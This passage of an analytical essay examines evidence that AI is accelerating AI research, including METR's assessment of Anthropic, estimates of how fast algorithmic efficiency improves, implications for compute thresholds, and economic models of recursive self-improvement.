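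Anthropic may instead have made one big jump with its Mythos models and otherwise kept its earlier pace. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit this explanation, but the unreleased models that METR included could not. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7× to 1.9×. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits well. That is still a large speedup, and it lies within METR's interval. A real acceleration therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

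METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, or about 11 of the extra 14 points a year. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, suggests that one was reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), which made progress easier for a given amount of research.

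The 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9× figure. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls on the company's chat system, some staff put their own speedup as high as 12×, but METR gave these answers little weight because people hadn't thought about them for long. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make major contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

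Benchmarks also cover only part of what a model can do. The index consists of well-specified tasks with answers that a computer or an expert can check. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the result significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. It removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement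 more than would be ideal.

This makes METR's independence important. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable.

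Readers who see only a company's public summary can miss important details. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. These details matter because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it.

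### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling the pace of progress takes more than doubling the work that researchers get done, because their ideas still need testing on chips. A common way to describe this is a research production function:

progress ∝ labour^a × experiment compute^(1−a)

A Cobb–Douglas function models the rate at which algorithmic efficiency grows as proportional to labour^a × compute^(1−a). The exponent a, between 0 and 1, gives the importance of research labour relative to experiment compute. If a is one half, quadrupling the labour with the same chips doubles the rate of growth, because the square root of four is two. Quadrupling both labour and chips quadruples the rate.

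*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses this function to estimate how much AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version.

Cotra begins with effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If training compute has kept growing at its old pace, efficiency must account for the whole acceleration, so its growth must have more than doubled. If efficiency and training compute each used to contribute one unit of growth, doubling the total from two to four requires three units from efficiency, so efficiency has to grow three times as fast. If efficiency used to contribute two units out of three, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gets a similar range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of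 it are uncertain.

To account for experiments, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so a is one half, and that experiment compute has not grown faster than before. The labour speedup is then the square of the speedup in efficiency growth, which gives 4× to 9×. The result depends heavily on a. Doubling efficiency growth requires a 2.7× labour speedup if a is 0.7, but a 10× speedup if a is 0.3.

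Cotra then adjusts for good ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra estimates that, after several months of this, the labour speedup at Anthropic may now be about 10×. This is a speedup in Greenblatt's strict sense, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside the company. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because a larger team spends more of its time on coordination.

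Cotra points out that 10× is close to the 12× in Anthropic's staff polls. This is weak support, because the poll results are the same quick answers that METR set aside. The estimate is much higher than many observers expected. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a 1.15× to 1.3× speedup in overall progress for the year.

### Whether more chips explain part of it

Cotra's estimate depends on the assumption that experiment compute has stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably hasn't. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute is different from experiment compute.

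Tadepalli uses exponents from Greenblatt, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. If AI multiplies research labour by K and the company also multiplies its experiment compute by K, progress is multiplied by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K. Labour accounts for 55% of that speedup and compute for 45%. If 80% of Anthropic's acceleration comes from this combination, AI's labour contributes 44% of the total, the extra compute 36%, and other causes 20%.

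Tadepalli's assumption also lowers Cotra's estimate. If chips grow in step with labour, a 2.5× labour speedup is enough to make efficiency grow 2.5 times as fast. The table shows how the required labour speedup changes with the amount of extra experiment compute, using Tadepalli's exponents and leaving out Cotra's adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

| Experiment compute, relative to its old trend | Labour speedup needed | Labour's part of the speedup |
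|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.3× | 100% |
| 1.5× | 3.8× | 80% |
| 2.5× | 2.5× | 55% |

There is some evidence that Anthropic used more chips for experiments. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, includes comments from the company's researchers. One said they could "spam 10 ideas" to see what works, and another said ideas and compute were the only remaining bottlenecks. Both comments are consistent with the company running many more experiments than it used to.

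Tadepalli concedes that the model's weak point is the cost of extra chips. It assumes that each additional chip costs the same as the last, but Anthropic has to buy more in a tight market or divert them from training and paying customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company will add fewer chips, and more of the credit belongs to AI's labour. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost of an additional chip rises about 2.5× every time experiment compute doubles.

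Anthropic's spending suggests that a full adjustment would have been difficult. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, for the research group Epoch AI) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If experiment compute was already growing fourfold a year along with the total, reaching 2.5 times its trend would have required a tenfold increase in one year. Anthropic could instead have moved chips from other uses, but that would not have been enough if experiments already took up more than 40% of the total.

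Tadepalli is probably right that chips account for some of the acceleration, but the full 45% looks too high. The middle row of the table seems more realistic. In that row, AI's labour would account for about 64% of Anthropic's acceleration (80% of METR's 80%), and researchers would be working nearly four times as fast. This is only a rough guess, because outsiders don't know how fast experiment compute has grown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, but measuring growth would take several snapshots over time.

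Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had given its researchers more to test, then AI also caused the speedup from those chips, and METR's 80% could be right. The split between chips and AI's labour matters to regulators either way. If faster research needs many more chips, a government can slow it by restricting experiment compute, which is one of Tadepalli's conclusions, but this would achieve less if AI's labour is enough without them.

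Davidson takes METR's result as evidence that extra labour alone can make research go about twice as fast, which would rule out the most pessimistic views about how much the supply of chips limits research. But the result is weaker evidence against those views if experiment compute also grew faster over the past year.

### Discoveries that outsiders can count

If AI has made research much faster, the effect might also show up in public. For METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected records of discoveries over time and looked for a change in the rate. They found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, a smaller one in mathematics, which is harder to measure, and no dramatic acceleration in optimisations, meaning faster or cheaper algorithms.

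Optimisations are the closest of these to compute multipliers, so the result is a reason for caution about Cotra's estimate. But it doesn't contradict METR's findings at Anthropic, because Cunningham and Rush could count only public discoveries. They think it quite plausible that laboratories also make undisclosed ones, and a company that redacts its estimates of algorithmic progress is unlikely to publish its best training methods.

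### The missing measurement

If Cotra is right that efficiency now grows two to three times as fast, compute thresholds will become outdated much sooner. In the earlier example of a model that needs ten times the threshold, efficiency doubled every year, so the compute needed for an equally capable model fell to the threshold in 3.3 years. That would take 1.7 years if efficiency grew twice as fast, and 1.1 years if it grew three times as fast.

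But none of this evidence directly measures a fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability. Code volume and task success measure the work that goes into research. Anthropic's index tracks how good its newest models are, but not how much compute the company would now need to train a model as good as last year's. Cotra infers faster efficiency growth from the improvement that training compute can't explain. Some of that improvement could come from inference compute, the operations used to run a trained model, since a model that works on each question for longer can score higher without any gain in training efficiency. A direct measurement would require comparing the training compute of models from different years that reach the same score.

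## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Comparing models from different years that reach the same score is hard in practice, because few models have both a known training compute and a score on the same test, and hardly any two scores match exactly. Researchers therefore often fit an equation to all the models they have data on and use it to calculate how fast the compute needed for a given score falls. A simple version is:

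score = p + q × log₁₀(C) + r × t

C is training compute and t is the date in years. A model gains q points from ten times the compute and r points from a year of better methods with the same compute, and p is a starting value. Here is an invented example with four models.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2024 | 10^24 | 50 |
| X | 2024 | 10^25 | 60 |
| Y | 2025 | 10^24 | 55 |
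| Z | 2025 | 10^25 | 65 |

Ten times the compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and a year of progress adds 5 at the same compute. In 2024, a score of 60 took 10^25 operations. In 2025, a model with 10^24 operations scores 55. Gaining the other five points takes half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of √10, so a score of 60 takes about 3.2 × 10^24 operations. The compute needed for that score has fallen by a factor of about 3.2 in a year. In general, if ten times the compute adds q points and a year adds r, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of 10^(r/q) each year.

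Real scores don't line up this neatly, and because the result depends on the ratio of r to q, an error in either can change it a lot. If ten times the compute actually raised scores by 20 points, the same yearly gain of 5 points would mean that the compute needed falls by a factor of only 1.8 a year.

### Three times a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) produced the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, scored by prediction error on two standard collections of text. They modelled the number of parameters and the amount of training data separately instead of combining them into compute. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, or fell 2.8× a year. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× to 1.8× a year. People usually round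 the estimate to 3×, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cited a 2024 study's range of 2× to 6×.

The true uncertainty is larger than that interval suggests. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers differ in skill as well as in resources. If model W in the example came from an unusually skilled laboratory and model X from an average one with more chips, the gap between them would understate the value of compute, making the estimate of q too small and the estimated yearly fall too large. Whitfill compared the estimated value of extra training data with results from controlled experiments, where the methods stay the same, and concluded that the rate might be nine times too high. The factor of nine applies to the exponent, so 3× a year would become 1.13×. This is a first-pass estimate, and the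 bias would run the other way if the laboratories with the most data also had the best methods.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that the agreement between the original estimate and other figures close to 3× is mostly a coincidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4× a year in 2025, and a study of AI model prices found that the efficiency of running models improves by about 3× a year. The price study measures the cost of running a model, which falls largely because developers distil their best models into small ones. That cost doesn't have to fall at the same rate as training compute.

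### Gains after pre-training

Ho and colleagues counted only pre-training, but many recent gains have come from post-training, especially from teaching models to reason at length before they answer. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), reviews the wider evidence. On hard science and mathematics questions, early reasoning models did about as well as conventional models with ten times the training compute, though they cost more to run.

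Nobody has a good estimate of how fast post-training improves each year, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for it. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3× a year without explaining it. If improvements in pre-training and post-training each cut the compute needed threefold a year, and the gains were independent, together they would cut it ninefold. Ho's best guess for all of training is about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Ho says this guess could easily change from one day to the next.

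### Catching up and moving ahead

When a leading laboratory first reaches a capability, other developers can usually match it later with much less compute. The catch-up rate is how fast the compute needed falls. The frontier rate is how fast better methods would improve the leading models at a given level of compute. It is harder to measure because it involves training runs that never took place, such as a huge run with ten-year-old methods.

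Catch-up can be faster because followers can learn from the leader's model. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the original. Distillation can't push the frontier forward in the same way, since the stronger model has to exist first. Followers also know that the ability is possible, and sometimes how the leader achieved it.

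The catch-up rate matters more for thresholds on compute, since followers are more likely than leaders to train models below them. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured this rate for models from 2023 to 2025, including gains from post-training and distillation. Scher set capability levels five points apart on an index that averages ten benchmarks, then drew a line for each level through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The weighted average of these lines was a fall in compute of about 60× a year, and the median was 16×.

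The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model beat the older one on most tests with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a fall of about 40× a year. The newer model reasons at length, so it uses more inference compute, but the two were very close in ability even before post-training.

The median is more believable than the average. The individual lines range from 2× to about 30,000× a year, and many run through only a handful of models. One line starts with Grok 3, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. Grok 3 had used a lot of compute for its ability, so the gap was not a tenfold improvement in methods within a week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B after a reader objected to them, the average fell to 44× but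 the median stayed at 16×. The reader also pointed out that developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, but agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up. Scher's overall estimate is 20× a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), on which Ho also worked, tries to exclude distilled models. It uses 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama to estimate how much additional compute raises the score, and attributes the remaining improvement over time to better methods. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given score falls about 6× a year. Scher objects that 12 models are very few, and that leaving out distillation makes little sense when estimating how fast followers catch up, since they will use existing models to train new ones whenever they can.

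| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8× to 5.3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training, without distilled models | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho's 2026 essay | All of training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | Catch-up, with post-training and distillation | 20× | 2× to 200× |

The estimates rise as they cover more ways to save compute and more recent models, so 3× and 60× don't really contradict each other. But the ranges overlap too much to tell how much each factor contributes.

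### Savings that grow with the training run

Most of these methods assume that an improvement saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or replace one part of a model and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same prediction error. Most changes saved little, and no change to transformers since 2017 halved the compute needed. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from the switch to transformers, predicted a 21.7× reduction in compute, but the changes together gave only 7.9×.

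That is far below the 22,000× improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. To look for the rest of the improvement, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformers' advantage grew with compute. They were 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target for prediction error and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one.

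The factor by which a new design reduces the compute needed grows with scale when error falls faster with compute under the new design than under the old one. If the avoidable part of the error falls in proportion to C^(−α) with the old design and C^(−β) with the new one, where C is compute, this factor grows in proportion to C^(1 − α/β). For example, when β is a quarter larger than α, the factor grows as C^0.2, so it becomes about 2.5 times larger each time compute increases a hundredfold.

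Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical size for a notable model in 2023. They estimated that, at this size, switching to transformers cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 352. A better balance between parameters and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, cut it by another factor of 3.7. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The first two changes, which both matter little in small runs, account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

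The exact numbers are uncertain. Ho notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so the result extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test improvements in data or post-training. But they may have understated scale dependence, because they treated mixtures of experts as a constant 2× gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies that found gains of 7× and 20×, growing with compute.

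If the main conclusion is right, part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas came from using a few old ideas in ever larger runs. The measured rate of progress then depends on which architecture is the baseline. Successive mixture-of-experts models of growing size appear to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but under the assumptions of Gundlach and colleagues they have a constant 2× advantage over ordinary transformers, and so show no yearly progress. Forethought, a research organisation, calculated from an earlier version of the study that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but only every 13 months at a fixed 10^18 operations. The slower rate is 1.9× a year, and most of it comes from the switch to transformers, which can't happen again.

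This kind of scale dependence can't explain Scher's result, because the models in that comparison already used transformers. Better data, distillation and post-training are more likely causes.

### Better data

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues from experience that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really better training data. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by combining public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years. They trained models with up to 10^19 operations and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed by 12×, while newer recipes cut it by 3.7×.

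Together, the two improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. This is close to the 1.6–1.7× a year for matching GPT-2 in the NanoGPT speedrun, and not far from Forethought's 1.9×. The efficiency of small training runs therefore seems to improve by less than 2× a year when developers rely on public methods and their models don't learn from a stronger one. Patel and Han suggest that their rate is below 3× partly because efficiency gains depend on scale, and partly because of the recipes, datasets and benchmarks they chose.

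They also warn that scale dependence may run the other way for data, which may account for a smaller share of the gains in large models than in small ones. Junk in the training data does more harm to a small model because it has little capacity, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped small runs but hurt sufficiently large ones.

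### The Chicago experiments

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, University of Chicago, 2025) divides innovations into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any size. It estimates from published results that transformers reduced the compute needed by 20× to 50× and mixtures of experts by 7× to 11×. Two compute-independent innovations, layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range) and rotary embeddings (a way of representing word order), each reduced it by about 1.7×.

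The team then trained small models at two sizes and measured how much compute each innovation saved. A figure below 1 means the innovation made training less efficient.

| Innovation | Classified as | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
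| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, with faster attention code | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

These experiments are weak evidence for the distinction. The compute-dependent innovations did better in the larger model, but neither beat the baseline, and the team did not test mixtures of experts or compare transformers with an older design. The gain from the supposedly compute-independent innovations fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. A commenter on the forum LessWrong noted that the version of the work then available had tested only one compute-dependent innovation, multi-query attention. The main purpose of multi-query attention is to make a finished model run more efficiently, which the experiment did not measure. The commenter added that researchers had first developed the largest advances on the team's list in small experiments, so discovering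 a method that works best at scale doesn't necessarily require a huge training run.

The literature review is more reliable than the experiments, and its finding that the largest single gains grow with scale matches that of Gundlach and colleagues. But Josephson (2025), a member of the team, also warns in the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that innovations that work for models of any size make compute thresholds harder to set, because models well below the threshold can keep improving.

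A small experiment can miss an improvement. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) examines Canon layers, a small addition to a transformer that mixes information between neighbouring tokens. An earlier comparison, using models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, had found no clear benefit. With at least ten times as many tokens and better data, models with Canon layers did better than those without them in every matched comparison. The experiment couldn't separate the effects of the extra tokens and the better data, so scale may not fully explain the result.

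### What an average hides

Suppose a new method saves 1.1× in a small run and 4× in a large one, and that the saving grows steadily in between.

| Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Saving | Compute with the new method (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 1.1× | 9.1 × 10^21 |
| 10^24 | 2.1× | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| 10^26 | 4× | 2.5 × 10^25 |

An analyst who pools all three sizes would report about a 2× reduction in compute. That predicts the small developer will need 4.8 × 10^21 operations, but it actually needs almost twice as many. The average overstates the reduction for a developer far below a threshold and understates it for one at the frontier. The overstatement is larger if the analyst measures only the largest models and applies their 4× reduction to everyone.

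A low compute threshold would therefore last longer than the average rate suggests. Forethought makes this point about a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 operations and assumes that compute requirements fall 3× a year. The difference is smaller for the European threshold of 10^25, because developers just below it train models nearly as large as those that produce the biggest savings.

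There are two reasons not to rely on this too much. First, distillation and careful data filtering can help small runs more than large ones, in which case the average understates the gain for a developer below the threshold. Second, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers found so many methods that favour large runs because they were planning large runs. A law that kept many developers below a fixed size would give them a strong reason to look for methods that work below it.

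### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders can measure past efficiency gains fairly well in small experiments, where they control the data, the methods and the compute. For the most capable models, they have to rely on estimates of training compute and on benchmarks, which soon become too easy to be useful for comparing models from different years. They often don't know whether a developer used distillation or how much compute went into post-training.

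The estimates are also old for such a fast-moving field. Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, and Scher's end in September 2025, just before Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast. Anthropic redacted its own estimates from METR's report.

Public evidence gives the current rate at which the compute needed falls only to within about a factor of five in either direction. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites a range of 3× to 60× a year, similar to Ho's range of 2× to 50×. A tenfold fall would take 3.3 years at the low end of Ho's range and seven months at the high end.

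## Whether progress can feed itself when compute is fixed

Most of the measured savings come from years when people did nearly all the research and had more chips for experiments each year. AI that does research could change the rate of progress. Better AI adds research labour, which raises algorithmic efficiency. A developer can then get either a more capable model or more copies of the current one from the same chips, and both add more research labour.

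This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out in a July 2026 research note for METR that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for accelerating growth or for research without humans. The term "software intelligence explosion" is narrower and means that AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone, with a fixed stock of chips. A regulator who watches chip purchases and data centres would see nothing unusual while this happened.

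### When each doubling comes faster than the last

Every improvement adds research labour, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a toy model of these two effects. In the model, each AI researcher writes one paper a month. Once they have written enough papers, efficiency doubles, and the same chips can run twice as many researchers. The table follows three doublings in two cases, which differ only in how quickly the work gets harder.

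| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, slowing case | Months | Papers needed, accelerating case | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the slowing case, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, but the workforce only doubles, so progress slows toward a stop. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers, which a doubled workforce finishes in three quarters of the time. If that pattern never changed, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, but physical limits would eventually stop it.

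Eth and Davidson use r for the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, because each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. In the table, r is about 0.6 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency doubles every 8 months and research input every 12, r is 1.5. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They raise the figure to between 1 and 4 because these estimates leave out post-training and new capabilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and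 2 because past gains came while researchers' supply of chips was growing.

Those last two adjustments are judgements, and either one is large enough to move r across 1. The model is therefore more useful for showing what to measure than for predicting an explosion.

### Capability and efficiency

In Eth and Davidson's model, enough mediocre researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model, published in October by the research organisation GovAI, splits AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does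 per unit of compute on those tasks.

Each part sets its own ceiling on research output:

output ≤ L + X

output ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is human research labour, and X is the AI labour the chips can supply, measured in human researchers. α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. Suppose the chips supply nine times as much labour as the human staff. If AI can do half the tasks, the second ceiling limits output to about six times what the staff could produce alone, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the second ceiling rises to several hundred times the staff's output, but the first ceiling still limits output to ten times.

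An explosion therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and each has its own version of r, which must be above 1. If only efficiency improves, AI systems do huge amounts of work on some tasks, but everything still waits for people to finish the rest. Improving only capability spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls about 2.5× a year, while the staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4× a year. This gives an r of 1.07 for efficiency. Half the weight in the efficiency figure is on the fall in the price of running models, excluding the effect of better hardware, because the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on that price. Compute thresholds are based on training operations, so an explosion driven by lower running costs wouldn't necessarily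 bring any model below them.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in time taken by a skilled person, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. The estimate also depends on how research work divides between short and long tasks. In the baseline, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. This gives an r of 3.45.

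The evidence for the capability figure is weak. The 60% comes from the 15 tasks in METR's test suite that took people more than four hours, which were not chosen to represent an AI researcher's working week. Including every task over one hour lowers that figure to about 30%, which reduces the capability r to roughly 1.4 if everything else stays the same.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values.

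| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

The 49% depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so Tadepalli stresses that it isn't the probability of an explosion. A more robust finding is that efficiency has the lower r in 80% of the simulations. In the baseline, lowering that r by about 6% would prevent an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than the other five inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

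Cotra estimates that efficiency at Anthropic now grows two to three times as fast as before. But research input has also grown faster, because AI labour now adds to that of the staff. Since r depends on the ratio between these two growth rates, the estimate alone doesn't settle whether progress can feed itself.

### Fifteen per cent a point

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Cunningham, Whitfill and seven other economists first released in July 2026, approaches the question through the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its condition for self-sustaining acceleration is a product of three numbers:

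(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the same ratio as r. The economists set it at 1, assuming that efficiency and research input both triple every year. In past data, models gain one point for about every 15% increase in effective compute. If one more point makes research more than 15% more productive, the next point comes sooner than the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than 15%.

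Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If Anthropic's staff were right that they had become four times as productive since then, each point raised productivity by about 9%. That is probably too high, because the fourfold figure is likely an overestimate and covers only labour. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, as Cotra assumes, quadrupling labour productivity only doubles research effort, or raises it by about 4% per point.

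But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the economists think the value of a point is rising. If, for illustration, the first ten points made research 1.5 times as productive and the last six brought the total to four times, each of the last six would be worth about 18%, which is above the threshold. The calculation also predates METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. It is reasonable evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining during 2025, but much weaker evidence about the end of 2026. Whitfill and Cunningham write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

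The model also allows for growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. Suppose two processes each take half of the compute in a training run, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a hundred. The total falls by only about half, and further progress depends on the process that AI can't improve. A METR experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun provides some evidence for this pattern. Agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while people continued to find improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

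### Too few chips for experiments

Experiment compute is the most obvious bottleneck, because experiments already use most research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so the 49% figure applies only if experiments are not the bottleneck.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace research compute, and got opposite results depending on how they measured compute. When they counted all research compute, the two were strong substitutes, so a laboratory with plenty of labour could manage with few chips. But labour and compute became strong complements once they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, in which case extra labour would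 achieve little without extra compute.

The difference comes from whether compute is measured as a total or by the number of full-size experiments it can support. If a company has ten times as much compute but its largest models also need ten times as much, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. The right measure depends on whether researchers need full-size experiments, which the data can't show.

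Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think small experiments may be enough. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Abundant AI labour could also design experiments better, catch bugs before a run starts and stop unpromising runs early. Work on prompting, or on the software that connects a model to tools, needs little compute. And as training becomes more efficient, a model of any given ability takes less compute to train, so the same chips can run more experiments.

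That last argument works when researchers want to test an idea on a model of a certain ability, but not when they need to know how a method behaves at a certain number of operations, as with a scale-dependent innovation. If that test requires a run of 10^25 operations, better methods can't reduce the number.

### What 36 innovations cost to develop

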